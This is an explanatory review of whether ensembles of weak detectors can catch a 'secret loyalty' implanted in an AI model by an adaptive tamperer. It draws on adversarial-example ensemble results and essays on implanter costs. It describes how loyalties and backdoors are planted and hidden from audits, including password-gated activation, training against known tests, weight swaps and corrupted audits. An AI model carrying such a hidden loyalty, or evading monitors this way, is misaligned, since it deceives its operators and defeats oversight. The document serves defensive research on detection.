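# Whether ensembles of weak detectors resist an adaptive model tamperer

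## Hidden loyalties, the tests that look for them, and an implanter who knows the tests

A hidden loyalty is a disposition in an AI model to advance a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of the people who operate, audit or use the model. Most of the literature uses the term "secret loyalty", and "principal" for the actor who benefits. A principal can be a person, an organization or a state. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, mentions hostile nations and executives at AI companies. The implanter is whoever gives the model the loyalty, by tampering with the model, its data or its training. The implanter and the principal may be the same, as when a chief executive acts for himself, or different, as when an engineer works for a foreign intelligence service.

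Hidden loyalties appeal to implanters because one compromised model can give them access to many systems. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) imagine an intelligence service that now has to break into software one system at a time but could reach much of an economy through a single coding model. They thought that models at the time still lacked the situational awareness and independence to scheme for a principal across every kind of task, but expected that to change soon. Researchers have already built narrower versions in the laboratory, making small models loyal to one politician so that they could try out audits on them.

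### How a loyalty differs from a backdoor

The backdoor is the older and better-studied form of tampering. An attacker trains a model to give a fixed response to a fixed trigger, such as an odd string of characters, and to behave normally otherwise.

In an invented case, a transport ministry uses a language model to help officials compare bids, and someone has tampered with the model to benefit a freight company called Norvik. In the backdoor version, the model recommends Norvik whenever the file contains the reference number 7741-K and behaves normally on all other files. In the loyalty version, the model favors Norvik without a fixed trigger. It rates Norvik's delivery risk a little low in one comparison, proposes a technical standard that only Norvik meets in another, and leaves a strike at Norvik's depot out of a press summary. When an official asks directly about Norvik, it gives a carefully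 balanced answer. The implanter supplied a goal without writing these four behaviors into the training data, and the model inferred from each situation what would serve that goal.

That contrast comes from an online essay, *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*. A tester can confirm a suspected backdoor by entering the trigger and looking at the output, but confirming a suspected loyalty requires comparing how the model treats Norvik and its competitors across many situations, then deciding whether the difference is more than noise. Loyalties do give the tester a place to start, because only a limited number of actors could plausibly be the principal, whereas a trigger can be any string. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, another online essay, estimates that there are roughly 25 high-priority candidates, plus another 500 to 2,000 if every technical insider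 at the leading laboratories is included.

The boundary between backdoors and loyalties is blurry in practice. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place both on one spectrum and study a point in the middle that they call a narrow secret loyalty. It has a specific principal and an activation condition that only the implanter knows. Under their statistical definition, the model is measurably more likely than the clean original to produce outputs that favor the principal when the condition is present, and the two models behave alike when it is absent. Full-blown loyalties become active in more circumstances and leave the choice of action to the model.

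### Three families of detector

A detector is any test of a model, an input or a training set that either raises an alarm or does not. Detectors relevant to hidden loyalties fall into three groups, based on what they examine.

A behavioral, or black-box, test evaluates a model only by its outputs. A person or, increasingly, another AI model presents the model under test with questions and staged situations, and a judge scores the transcripts. A score above some threshold raises an alarm. Lamerton and Roger's tests included asking the model directly about its loyalties, writing the first words of its answer and letting it finish, and running Petri, an automated auditing agent that conducts whole conversations.

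How much such a test can find depends on what the auditor already knows, which Lamerton and Roger divided into five levels. At level one, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives. At level two, the auditor also knows that the objective may be a loyalty. Level three adds the activation condition, level four adds the principal instead, and level five adds both. In practice, an auditor with no tip-off is at level one or two.

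A behavioral test misses an implant that stays dormant while the test runs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses of machine-learning systems, gives the arithmetic for rare failures in general. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure. A million random prompts would be just as unlikely to reveal a loyalty with an equally rare activation condition. By contrast, Banerjee and Aarne consider a constant political slant fairly easy to find, because repeated questions on sensitive topics bring it out.

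A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text, and returns a score for some property, such as deception. In the simplest kind, the score is a weighted sum, w·h + b, where h is the list of activations at one layer and the tester has fitted the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. Again, a score above a threshold raises an alarm. Auditors call the method white-box because it needs access to the model's internals.

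A probe can fail because its labelled examples taught it to look for the wrong pattern. Simple linear probes caught one kind of backdoored model in earlier work, but Lamerton and Roger treat it as an open question whether that success carries over to deceptive models that have gone through adversarial training. A probe can also fail because the tester's inputs don't produce any activations that would reveal the loyalty. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* is fairly hopeful about this second problem, because a model with a standing loyalty has to weigh each situation for opportunities, and the weighing might show in its activations even when the model then does nothing. There is less reason for hope if the loyalty is behind a password, since the weighing may begin only once the password appears. A reader who replied to the essay pointed out that language models already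 hold a great deal of information about governments, companies and public figures, so a detailed internal picture of the principal is no sign of loyalty.

A data audit examines the training documents, their sources, and the records of who changed them, rather than the model itself. It can identify suspect documents or a gap in the records. It can miss an implant that never passed through the recorded data. It can also miss data that looks harmless, since experiments have shown that a model can acquire a disposition from documents that even a well-informed judge would approve.

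Scale makes filtering harder. Banerjee and Aarne start from an experiment in which 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), were enough to plant a simple backdoor. A filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text would force the attacker to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens, their figure for a very large model. Their calculation assumes that the filter never discards clean text. If it discarded even one clean token in a thousand, the developer would lose 100 billion of them. The example can support either side of the argument about stacking detectors, because the attacker needs a thousand times more text but that text is still a tiny share of the training set. A loyalty probably takes more data to instill than a simple backdoor does, which would make filtering somewhat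 more effective.

### What the implanter can touch

The US standards institute NIST (2025) treats an attacker's capabilities and knowledge as separate dimensions in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A NIST presentation lists the main capabilities as control over the training set, control over the model, control over source code, and the ability to query the system. A slightly different division is more useful for hidden loyalties, because which detectors are worth running depends on what the implanter can access.

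An implanter who can influence only some of the training data is in the weakest position. Outsiders who place text on the public internet cannot tell whether it will survive filtering or be used in training at all, an approach Banerjee and Aarne call "spray and pray". An employee with access to the smaller, private datasets that developers use late in training has an advantage over outsiders because they may be able to study the filters. All three families of detector have something to examine in both cases.

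An implanter who controls the whole training process can choose the data and the training method, and may also be able to edit the records. In that case, a data audit is only as reliable as the records are hard to tamper with. Behavioral tests and probes can still be used on the resulting model.

An implanter with access to the finished weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can skip all this and replace the approved model with another. The data audit then finds nothing because the approved model's data was clean, and any tests auditors ran before the swap were on the wrong model. More detectors do not help here, but a checksum, a short value computed from the weights, shows whether the weights in use are the ones that passed the audit.

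An implanter who can tamper with the audit itself has the strongest position. If the implanter can weaken the data filter or corrupt the model that scores the transcripts, an ensemble of ten detectors may work no better than one. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers check for this by planting samples they know to be malicious and seeing whether the filter still catches them.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note, sorts companies by how many of these routes they have closed. Under its Plan A, a company prevents swaps, audits the finished model and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. Plan B drops the record. Plan C also drops the protection against swaps, leaving only the audit. The note's author suspected in January 2026 that the leading companies were at Plan C, while *How Secret Loyalty Differs from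 Standard Backdoor Threats* puts most of them near Plan B. On either estimate, most companies could not yet run a complete data audit. A swap or a corrupted audit defeats any number of detectors, so the case for or against stacking detectors applies only to implanters whose access is limited to the data or the training process.

### Static and adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker knows the defenses and designs the attack around them, while a static attacker ignores them. The distinction comes largely from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a classifier err, often by slightly altering a picture. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defense. The attacker may use everything known about the defense, within the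 threat model, which is the agreed statement of what attackers can do. If the defender then changes the defense, a new adaptive attack must account for the change.

The reason to test defenses against an adaptive attacker is older than computing. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, the second of which was that a system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". In the modern form given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), a cryptosystem's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else as public.

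Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They think it is unreasonable to assume that a defense can stay secret, and that a test against attackers who do not adapt has very little value. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) notes that the code of many detectors is public and that attackers can infer or steal the rest. Hidden loyalties add another reason not to rely on secrecy, because some of the most likely implanters work for the developer. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives, who can often override security controls and may influence the review that is supposed to catch them.

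According to Carlini and colleagues, the principle still lets a defender keep a small secret, provided that it is easy to replace and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. In an audit, a new random selection of test scenarios each time might qualify, but the general method would not. Forethought raises the possibility that companies should also restrict access to details of their audits, which means hoping that part of the system can stay secret too.

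Two cautions apply when extending the lesson from image classifiers to hidden loyalties. First, a successful adaptive attack refutes a claim of robustness but does not prove the defense useless, as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes in its re-examination of thirteen published defenses. Second, the order of moves can differ. The attacker of an image classifier works against a finished defense, while an implanter has to commit to an implant before the final audit. Forethought suggests research in which the defender moves last and has plenty of computation.

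### Misses, false alarms and the any-alarm rule

A detector's miss rate is the share of tampered models that pass it, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. The false alarm rate is easy to neglect. When Lamerton and Roger gave their automated auditor both the principal and the activation condition, their smallest clean model produced loyal-looking outputs 70% of the time, though nobody had trained it to be loyal to anyone. An auditor who treated every such output as a sign of tampering would have flagged a clean model.

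An ensemble combines several detectors into one verdict. Under the simplest rule, called any-alarm, the ensemble raises an alarm if at least one of its detectors does. A tampered model then gets through only if every detector misses it, so the ensemble's miss rate can be no higher than that of its best member. But its false alarm rate can be no lower than that of its worst member. Suppose that three detectors each miss 40% of tampered models and each flag 5% of clean ones. Together they miss at most 40%, possibly far less, and they flag between 5% and 15% of clean models. The exact rates depend on how often the detectors err on the same models. If 15% is too many false alarms, the auditor has to raise the thresholds, and each detector then misses more tampered models.

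These rates are fixed only against a static implanter. An adaptive one picks the implant, and so has a hand in the miss rate. Let *a* stand for any implant that the implanter could build and that would still be of use to the principal. Then, at fixed thresholds,

max over *a* of P(every detector misses *a*) ≤ min over detectors *i* of [max over *a* of P(detector *i* misses *a*)].

The right side is the chance that the best single detector misses the implant best designed to beat it. The left side is the chance that the whole ensemble misses the implant best designed to beat all of its detectors at once. The left side can never be larger, so an extra detector never raises the chance of a miss, but it may not lower it by much. If one implant can pass every test nearly as easily as it passes the hardest, the two sides are almost equal and combining detectors helps the auditor very little.

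Sceptics of stacking detectors expect that an implanter who knows them all will treat them as a single target and find an implant that passes every one. They point to image classification, where Carlini and colleagues reported that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defenses to be incorrect.

Supporters of stacking reply that every added detector forces the implanter to accept a weaker loyalty, use more data or run a greater risk of exposure, even when the implant gets through. They do not need implanting to be impossible. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets the goal as deterrence, which means making implanting hard enough, and the consequences of getting caught serious enough, that a rational actor would not try.

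## The case that stacking weak defenses fails: evidence from image classifiers

Sceptics of stacking detectors rely on research into adversarial examples because people in that field have been combining defenses, and attacking the combinations, since at least 2017. In a typical adversarial example, an attacker slightly changes many of the color values in a photograph that a network correctly labels "cat". The network then labels it "truck", although a person still sees the same cat.

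Distortion is the size of the alteration. Many of the figures below use the ordinary straight-line distance between two images,

d(x\*, x) = √( Σᵢ (x\*ᵢ − xᵢ)² ),

where x is the original image, x\* is the altered one, and i runs over all the pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Distortion serves as a measure of the attacker's cost. With no limit on it, an attacker could simply paste in a picture of a truck, and the label "truck" would then be right. So a defense works if it forces the attacker to change so much that a person would notice, and a combination is worth having if it forces a clearly larger change than its best member does alone.

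He, Wei and colleagues (2017) made that comparison in *Adversarial Example Defenses* and believed they were the first to do so systematically. They used two standard image collections, MNIST (small grayscale pictures of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten categories). From each they drew 100 test images at random, set aside those the classifier already got wrong, and attacked the rest. Their attacker knew the network, its parameters and every defense. To keep the distortions comparable, they used the same kind of computer search for every attack, looking for a small change that would produce a wrong label and get past the defense.

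### Two ensembles whose parts should have covered each other's gaps

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposed the first of the combinations. Its detector runs the classifier on an image and on two simplified copies of it. One copy has fewer shades, which removes small changes to many pixels. The other replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbors, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The detector raises an alarm if the classifier's predicted probabilities differ too much between any two of the three versions. An auditor who pairs a probe with a behavioral test reasons in much the same way, expecting each to catch what the other misses. Against static attackers, the detector was 99.74% accurate on a test set of half clean and half adversarial images.

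The combined detector did much worse against an attacker who knew about it. He et al. got past it with every image they attacked, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the average distortion was 4.76, 23.3% higher than the 3.86 for the reduction in shades alone. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.601, compared with 0.945 for the reduction in shades alone.

The CIFAR-10 result looks odd because adding a test cannot make it easier to pass all the tests. Part of the explanation is probably that the search finds a small change, but not necessarily the smallest, and has particular trouble with the reduction in shades. The two figures also come from slightly different tasks. On its own, the reduction in shades was applied before classification, and the attacker had to produce a wrong label after it. In the combination, it was part of a detector that allowed some tolerance. The safest reading is that the combination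 gave no measurable gain on CIFAR-10, rather than that it weakened the defense.

The smoothing filter added almost nothing on either dataset. With the filter that had worked best for Xu and his co-authors, attacking a smoothed MNIST classifier required a distortion of 1.29, slightly less than the 1.38 for an undefended one, so the ensemble of two defenses had, in effect, only one that worked. On CIFAR-10, the detector's alarm score averaged 0.168 for the altered photographs and 0.225 for the untouched originals, so it rated the tampered images as less suspicious than the real ones. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because the clean images would have set off the alarm first.

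The second combination was an ensemble of specialists that Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné had proposed the same year. For ten digits, it uses 21 networks. One is a generalist that covers all ten digits. Ten are specialists, one per digit, each covering the digits that attackers can most easily make that digit resemble. The other ten each cover the digits that one of the specialists leaves out. The system is confident when all the networks that can vote for a digit agree on it, and low agreement is a sign of an attack. Abbasi and Gagné assumed that no attacker could fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists at once.

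He and colleagues did that for every image they tried, and got a unanimous vote for a wrong digit that they had picked at random beforehand. The average distortion was 2.50, which they put at 81.2% above the figure for a single classifier. That percentage implies a baseline of 1.38, which apparently comes from attacks in which any wrong digit would do. Steering a classifier to one chosen digit is harder, so some of the rise may come from the goal rather than from the 11 networks (the generalist and ten specialists) that had to agree on it. The ensemble was weakest where its designers had concentrated their effort. For the 33 images where the chosen digit was one that classifiers under attack commonly confuse with the true one, the average distortion was only 1.86.

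### Three unrelated detectors under the any-alarm rule

The last combination is the closest to a stack of independent audits. He and colleagues ran three detectors together on CIFAR-10, each built by a different research group and not designed to work with the others. Gong's group had trained a separate classifier to tell clean images from altered ones. Metzen's group had trained a similar classifier on the activations of the network's inner layers, so their detector resembles the probes that auditors now use on language models. Feinman's group had built a statistical model of the activations that ordinary images produce in the last hidden layer, and flagged images whose activations did not fit.

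The ensemble used the any-alarm rule. If D₁(x), D₂(x) and D₃(x) are the three detectors' scores for an image x, and a score above zero means an alarm, then the ensemble's score is

D(x) = max( D₁(x), D₂(x), D₃(x) ),

and it raises an alarm when D(x) is above zero. The formula is simple, but a large part of the sceptical case rests on it. The maximum of three scores is itself a score, so the ensemble is just another detector, and an attacker who can beat one detector can go about beating this one in the same way. Without any detectors, the attack needed an average distortion of 0.11. With all three it needed 0.18, a rise of about 60%, and this was hardly more than the strongest of the three required alone.

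| Combination | Images | No defense | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | about 1.38 | not measured | 2.50 |
| Three unrelated detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | slightly under 0.18 | 0.18 |

(The two CIFAR-10 baselines differ, probably because each defense came with its own network.)

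To find out why the third detector in a stack adds so little, He and colleagues altered images to fool one detector, then tested them on the other two. An adversarial example transfers when it also fools a system the attacker did not target.

| Images made to fool | Also fooled Gong's | Also fooled Metzen's | Also fooled Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
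| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

The six figures average about 54%, but their spread is more informative. If a defender who runs Gong's detector adds Feinman's, the addition stops four of every 100 images tailored to evade Gong's. If the defender starts with Feinman's and adds Gong's, the addition stops 79 of every 100 images tailored to evade Feinman's. The value of a second detector therefore depends on which detector the attacker prepared for. Even the 79 are stopped only if the attacker doesn't know about the addition, because an attacker who prepared for all three detectors got past all three. Transfer rates as high as 96% also mean that the detectors' misses are far from independent, which changes how to calculate their combined miss rate.

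### Why higher distortion did not count as success

In most of these tests, the attacker had to distort images more to get past the stacked defenses. He and colleagues still considered the defenses a failure because the altered images looked right, so the attacker could add the extra distortion without anyone noticing.

The claim that the distortions are small is convincing for the photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and a distortion of 0.18 spread over all of them typically changes each one by less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The claim is more debatable for the digits. A distortion of 4.76 on an MNIST image is equivalent to turning about 23 of its 784 pixels from black to white. He and colleagues called that "still very small", but a viewer might well notice it, even if the digit remained easy to read.

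The choice of baseline matters as well. Feature squeezing made the attacker's changes about three times as large as they were with no defense. Against its strongest part alone, the full combination made the changes 23% larger in one collection and no larger in the other. The comparison with the strongest part is the relevant one for stacking, since a defender who already has the best single test wants to know how much the rest of the stack adds.

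The strongest sceptical argument these results support is that having to beat a whole stack of detectors at once hinders an informed attacker only slightly. Detectors that different groups develop on similar data tend to share blind spots, so a change that passes the hardest of them will pass most of the others with little extra effort. Good results against static attackers do not rule this out, as feature squeezing's 99.74% shows. If the argument also holds for hidden loyalties, an auditor's fourth or fifth test will add little to the effort an informed implanter needs to pass the first three.

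The study is small, covering three combinations of defenses and fewer than 200 images, and the defenses are now outdated. Its conclusion still matters mainly because other researchers kept reaching it with newer and better defenses.

### The reply that more, and more varied, defenses do better

In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) accepted that attackers can easily get around a small set of weak defenses, but thought a much larger and more varied set would fix this. They built 72 weak defenses for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred categories. Each weak defense applies one transformation to the picture, such as a rotation, a blur or heavy compression, and then classifies the result with a network trained only on pictures transformed that way. The ensemble combines the outputs by voting or averaging. A change tuned to the original picture should still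 fool the networks after some of the transformations, but not after most of them.

The ensembles worked well against attackers who did not know about the defense. In one such test, a member picked at random mislabeled 52.25% of the altered images, while the average of all the members mislabeled 34.64%. Larger ensembles also tended to do better.

Unlike many researchers who proposed defenses at the time, Meng and colleagues also tested attackers who knew every member and the voting rule. They measured distortion as the length of the change divided by the length of the original image, and tested ten limits on it. The share of altered CIFAR-100 images that fooled the majority vote rose from 7.4% at the tightest limit, 0.05, to 71.8% at the loosest, 0.275, where each image fooled 18 of the 22 members on average. Attacking an image took less than two seconds at the tightest limit and 34 seconds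 at the loosest, about 10 and 170 times as long as an attack that ignored the defense. With 72 members on MNIST, it took about ten minutes. Meng and colleagues concluded that a defender can make attacks slower by adding members, which is what supporters of stacking say about implanters.

These tests were real but not very demanding. To keep the running time reasonable, Meng and colleagues built the attack from a fast one-step method, and He and colleagues had already warned that this method can fail where slower ones succeed. So the 7.4% is better read as the result of one quick attack than as a limit on what an informed attacker could do. Ten minutes of computing per image also would not deter anyone with a serious motive. In a second test with a stronger kind of attack, the attacker succeeded more often when it knew more of the ensemble's members, and the distortion did not increase.

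Meng and colleagues also argued that the strongest altered images were so distorted that a person or a separate detector would catch them. When they added a detector on MNIST, it flagged 89.8% of these images. The detector was Feinman's, one of the three that He's group had beaten in 2017. The attacker in the new test had adapted to the vote but not to the detector. The transfer table gives some reason to doubt that the 89.8% rate would last, since Feinman's detector let through more than nine in ten images that attackers had made for other detectors.

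Within the year, Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) independently used the same 72 transformations in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* to test whether the protection came from the transformations themselves or from their number. They separated 14 reversible transformations, such as shifts, flips and quarter turns, from 58 irreversible ones, such as blurring and compression. All tests were on MNIST.

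With one common attack, an image made to fool one reversible member also fooled another 59.71% of the time on average, and targeting a single member cut the whole reversible ensemble's accuracy to 32.64%. Two other attacks hardly transferred. Images from one of them fooled a second member less than 5% of the time on average, whichever member they were made for. But when Liao and colleagues directed that same attack at all the members together, the ensemble's accuracy fell to about 20%. Low transfer therefore protects an ensemble much less against an attacker who targets every member than against one who targets a single member.

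Ensembles built from irreversible transformations did better, keeping an accuracy of around 50% under the common attack whatever the voting rule. Adding more of these transformations brought no further gain, which is direct evidence against the idea that more defenses give more protection. Even the 50% figure may overstate their robustness, because the attacks that Liao and colleagues had designed for ensembles could not be used on irreversible transformations, so these members faced only images made for other targets. Some kinds of variety seem to help a little, as ATHENA claims, but quantity does not seem to.

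### Later re-examinations of published defenses

In 2017 almost no researchers who proposed a defense tested it against adaptive attacks. About a third did in 2018, and most did by 2020. Florian Tramèr and three colleagues re-examined thirteen defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* to find out whether the better testing had produced better defenses. Three of the thirteen were ensembles that looked like the strongest of their kind. Tramèr's team scored each defense by robust accuracy, the share of images that the system still labels correctly under attack.

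In the first ensemble, each network answers a different yes-or-no question about the image, so a few wrong answers should not change the result. Tramèr's group reduced its robust accuracy from the 57% its designers had reported to below 5%. The second ensemble was trained with a reward for disagreement among its members. Its accuracy fell from 48.4% to zero, mostly because the group ran existing attacks for longer than its designers had. The third mixed networks of different numerical precision. Its designers had reported 13.5%, and the group's first and simplest attack reduced this to 1.5% with about a third of the distortion that the original test had allowed. Citing He's paper, the group wrote that "ensembles of weak defenses still appear weak".

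They also found that complicated defenses often depended on one or two components, and once those failed the rest did not matter. Combining defenses sometimes made them weaker. Several designers had added their idea to adversarial training, in which developers attack a classifier during training and teach it the right answers, and many of the resulting systems were less robust than adversarial training alone. An auditor who adds an alarm under the any-alarm rule cannot make the ensemble less robust in this way, but a developer can make a model less robust by adding a safeguard that changes how it learns.

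Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern four years later in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The defense reads each image at several resolutions, adds noise, and combines predictions from several layers of one network. Unusually, changes that pushed its answer toward "cat" looked somewhat like a cat, which is often a sign of real robustness. Under a standard package of attacks, its robust accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues used existing techniques to design attacks for this defense, which lowered those figures to 11% and 14%.

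The first version of their attack mistakenly allowed changes up to ten times larger than the rules permitted, an error that one of the defense's creators found. The lower figures above come from the corrected attack, tested on 100 images. Claims that an ensemble has failed need as much checking as claims that it works.

Zhang and colleagues name three approaches that have held up: adversarial training, mathematical certification, and randomized smoothing, which averages many predictions on noisy copies of an image. Randomized smoothing is a kind of ensemble, but it has a probabilistic guarantee that ordinary ensembles lack.

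Adversarial training also limits the sceptics' case, because it can make an ordinary ensemble useful. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) tested single networks and ensembles on CIFAR-10 under a long attack of 500 steps. Without adversarial training, a pair of networks kept a robust accuracy of 2%, compared with 4% for a single network. One adversarially trained network kept 44%. An ensemble of two such networks, trained separately, kept 47%, the same as one network of about their combined size. Two networks trained together, with every attack aimed at the pair as a unit, kept 52%.

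So combination did help here, by five points over the best alternative of equal size, but only after the designers included the adaptive attacker in training. The plain pair also shows that weak tests can mislead, since it had still scored between 30% and 38% under a 20-step attack. *CARE* (2024) reports a similar split for classifiers in computer security. An adaptive attack easily defeated simple ensembles, while an ensemble trained jointly against several attacks resisted, at least in the researchers' own tests.

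*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass language models' defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in the text a model processes). In all these experiments, on both images and text, the attacker alters an input and can retry with little effort, whereas a model tamperer has to alter the model itself.

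## The case that every added test raises the implanter's costs

Supporters of stacking detectors think lessons from image classification apply poorly to hidden loyalties, because a failed attempt does almost no harm to an image attacker but can do serious harm to an implanter. An implanter has to get a particular goal into a model that other people are also working on, keep it there for months, and avoid leaving evidence that could end a career or start a diplomatic crisis.

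Most of the arguments for this view come from writers comparing hidden loyalties with harmful goals that models pick up by accident during training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives five reasons why loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental goals, but adds that this does not make them easy to defend against. The comparison also doesn't show that loyalties are easier to catch than altered pictures, so some of these arguments are better replies to the sceptics than others.

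### Getting a loyalty in and keeping it there

An accidental goal arises within the training process, but an implanter has to reach that process from outside. According to the online essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, this gives the developer two chances to stop the attempt. First, the implanter has to go through something the developer controls, such as a data store, a code repository or a system for collecting human feedback, and the developer can restrict access to it and require several people to approve each change. If that fails, the tampering may still leave traces in logs, in the data, or in differences between saved copies of the weights. The essay cites an experiment in which auditors worked out a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had produced it. By contrast, when an attacker prepares an image using a private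 copy of a classifier, the defender has only the image to examine.

The loyalty also has to last. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical year-long training run in which the implanter acts in month nine. The remaining three months of ordinary training may remove the loyalty unless the implanter has also made the model resist such changes. The implanter cannot count on avoiding this by acting at the very end, because developers keep training their models after release. Resistance to change gives auditors another thing to look for. Joe Kwon, in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, suggests testing whether a model resists attempts to alter its goals.

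Kwon thinks the most dangerous loyalties will also have to spread from model to model, because the model someone tampers with today will probably not be the one in use when AI systems hold real power. A loyal model can favor its principal in countless small ways, but it can pass the loyalty on only by interfering with how the next model is built, which narrows where defenders need to look. Kwon cautions that the models doing the monitoring may already be compromised. The argument also doesn't apply to a model capable enough to act decisively for its principal without a successor, which Kwon expects to come later.

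*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that implanters will wait until AI systems can do AI research, then direct one to do the technical work. The instructions would have to be in fairly ordinary language and specific enough to direct the attack, so the developer could search its employees' chat logs for them. This is promising if the prediction is right and the logs are complete. But the essay also warns that senior staff can bypass monitoring, and an implanter who used an AI system elsewhere would leave no chat log with the developer.

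Outside computing power also makes an implanter more like an image attacker. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* concedes that an implanter who knows which audits the developer will run can keep refining the method until the resulting model passes them. Retrying is much less risky on a private copy than on the real model, though each attempt still requires training a model rather than changing some pixels.

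### A list of suspects

The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the existence of a specific principal a "tractable defensive foothold". An auditor who suspects a secret loyalty can list plausible principals and check for loyalty to each one, whereas the hidden goal of an accidentally misaligned model could be almost anything.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests several tests for loyalty to a particular person. One is to check whether the model more readily agrees to a harmful request when that person appears to be making it. Another is to train a probe to recognize deference and see whether it responds to descriptions of the person. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of a longer paper, recommends matched controls, which in the Norvik case would mean asking the model the same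 questions about comparable freight companies. To save effort, Kwon proposes running general tests first and name-by-name tests only on models that look suspicious.

One objection is that implanters can draw up the same list of suspects as auditors. A reader of the essay on schemer motivations pointed out that these tests are obvious enough that a competent attacker could have trained against them. Its author agreed, but still thought the narrower search was easier. The auditor also has to test for loyalty to every suspect, which takes considerable resources for each one, while the implanter has to hide loyalty to only one. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, auditors who knew the principal did better but still missed most of the tampering, so a list of suspects seems helpful but insufficient.

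A list can also miss a principal that is an office, such as the US presidency, rather than a person. A test built around the current president's name might fail to detect a loyalty to whoever holds the office next.

### Posing as the principal

A model that takes secret orders needs some way to tell its principal from everyone else. It might expect a password, ask for something only the principal would know, or recognize the principal's writing style. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* treats this need as a weakness that auditors can exploit by making the model believe it is talking to its principal and then watching what it does. Image classification has no equivalent weakness, because altering a picture to fool a classifier doesn't involve recognizing a principal.

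How often auditors could use this weakness depends on the kind of loyalty. The essay describes three kinds: a model may promote the principal's interests, work better or more obediently on the principal's orders, or think too well of the principal. The model has to recognize the principal to give its orders special treatment, but not to hold a biased opinion of it. Promoting the principal's interests might also require recognition, since those interests change and the model has to keep up with them, but it could often follow the interests of a head of state or a large company through the news. The model in the Norvik example favored the company without ever hearing from it.

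Passwords make impersonation much harder, because an auditor who has guessed the principal still does not know the password. But a loyalty that requires a password does nothing until someone delivers the password, and a monitor of the deployed model could catch each delivery. An implanter who wants protection from impostors therefore has to accept either a loyalty that is active less often or a greater risk of exposure later.

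*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that the implanter needs a test that reveals the loyalty to know whether the tampering worked, and that defenders might discover the same test. Defenders might also tamper with their own models to learn what marks the tampering leaves. The author claims only that defenders could do these things, not that they are likely to.

### The implanter's own alignment problem

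Nobody can yet train a model toward a chosen goal and be sure that it has learned that goal and no other, which researchers call the alignment problem. Implanters face a stricter form of this problem because they succeed only if the model has the particular hidden goal they chose, while any harmful hidden goal is a problem for the developer.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an implanter working for Kim Jong Un, who wants a model to lean toward North Korea's view in conversations about sanctions or nuclear policy and to behave normally otherwise. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, or to be malicious in many settings, and ordinary tests would reveal either. Similar spillover occurred when researchers trained models on insecure computer code. The data contained nothing about values, but the models also endorsed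 violence and said that AIs should enslave humans.

If training is this imprecise, extra tests should make the implanter's job harder. Each test adds a setting in which the model has to look normal, so the implanter has to teach a goal with more exceptions. This argument for stacking is plausible, but the essay's author admits there is little sign that spillover stops implanters in practice, because in two experiments with implanted loyalties, one of them Lamerton and Roger's, the models behaved as intended and showed no unexpected behavior elsewhere. The author expects implanting to remain feasible as models improve.

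A reader of Kwon's essay argued that implanting is easy because language models already contain so much knowledge about governments and companies. An implanter would need to teach only the connection between a cue and the behavior of a secret supporter. Kwon accepted the point about knowledge but replied that a lasting disposition to act on it is harder to instill than a fixed response to a trigger, though he did not say how much harder. The experiments so far involve narrow loyalties or a simple liking for a country, so they do not settle whether an implanter could reliably instill a broader loyalty, in which the model chooses its own opportunities to act.

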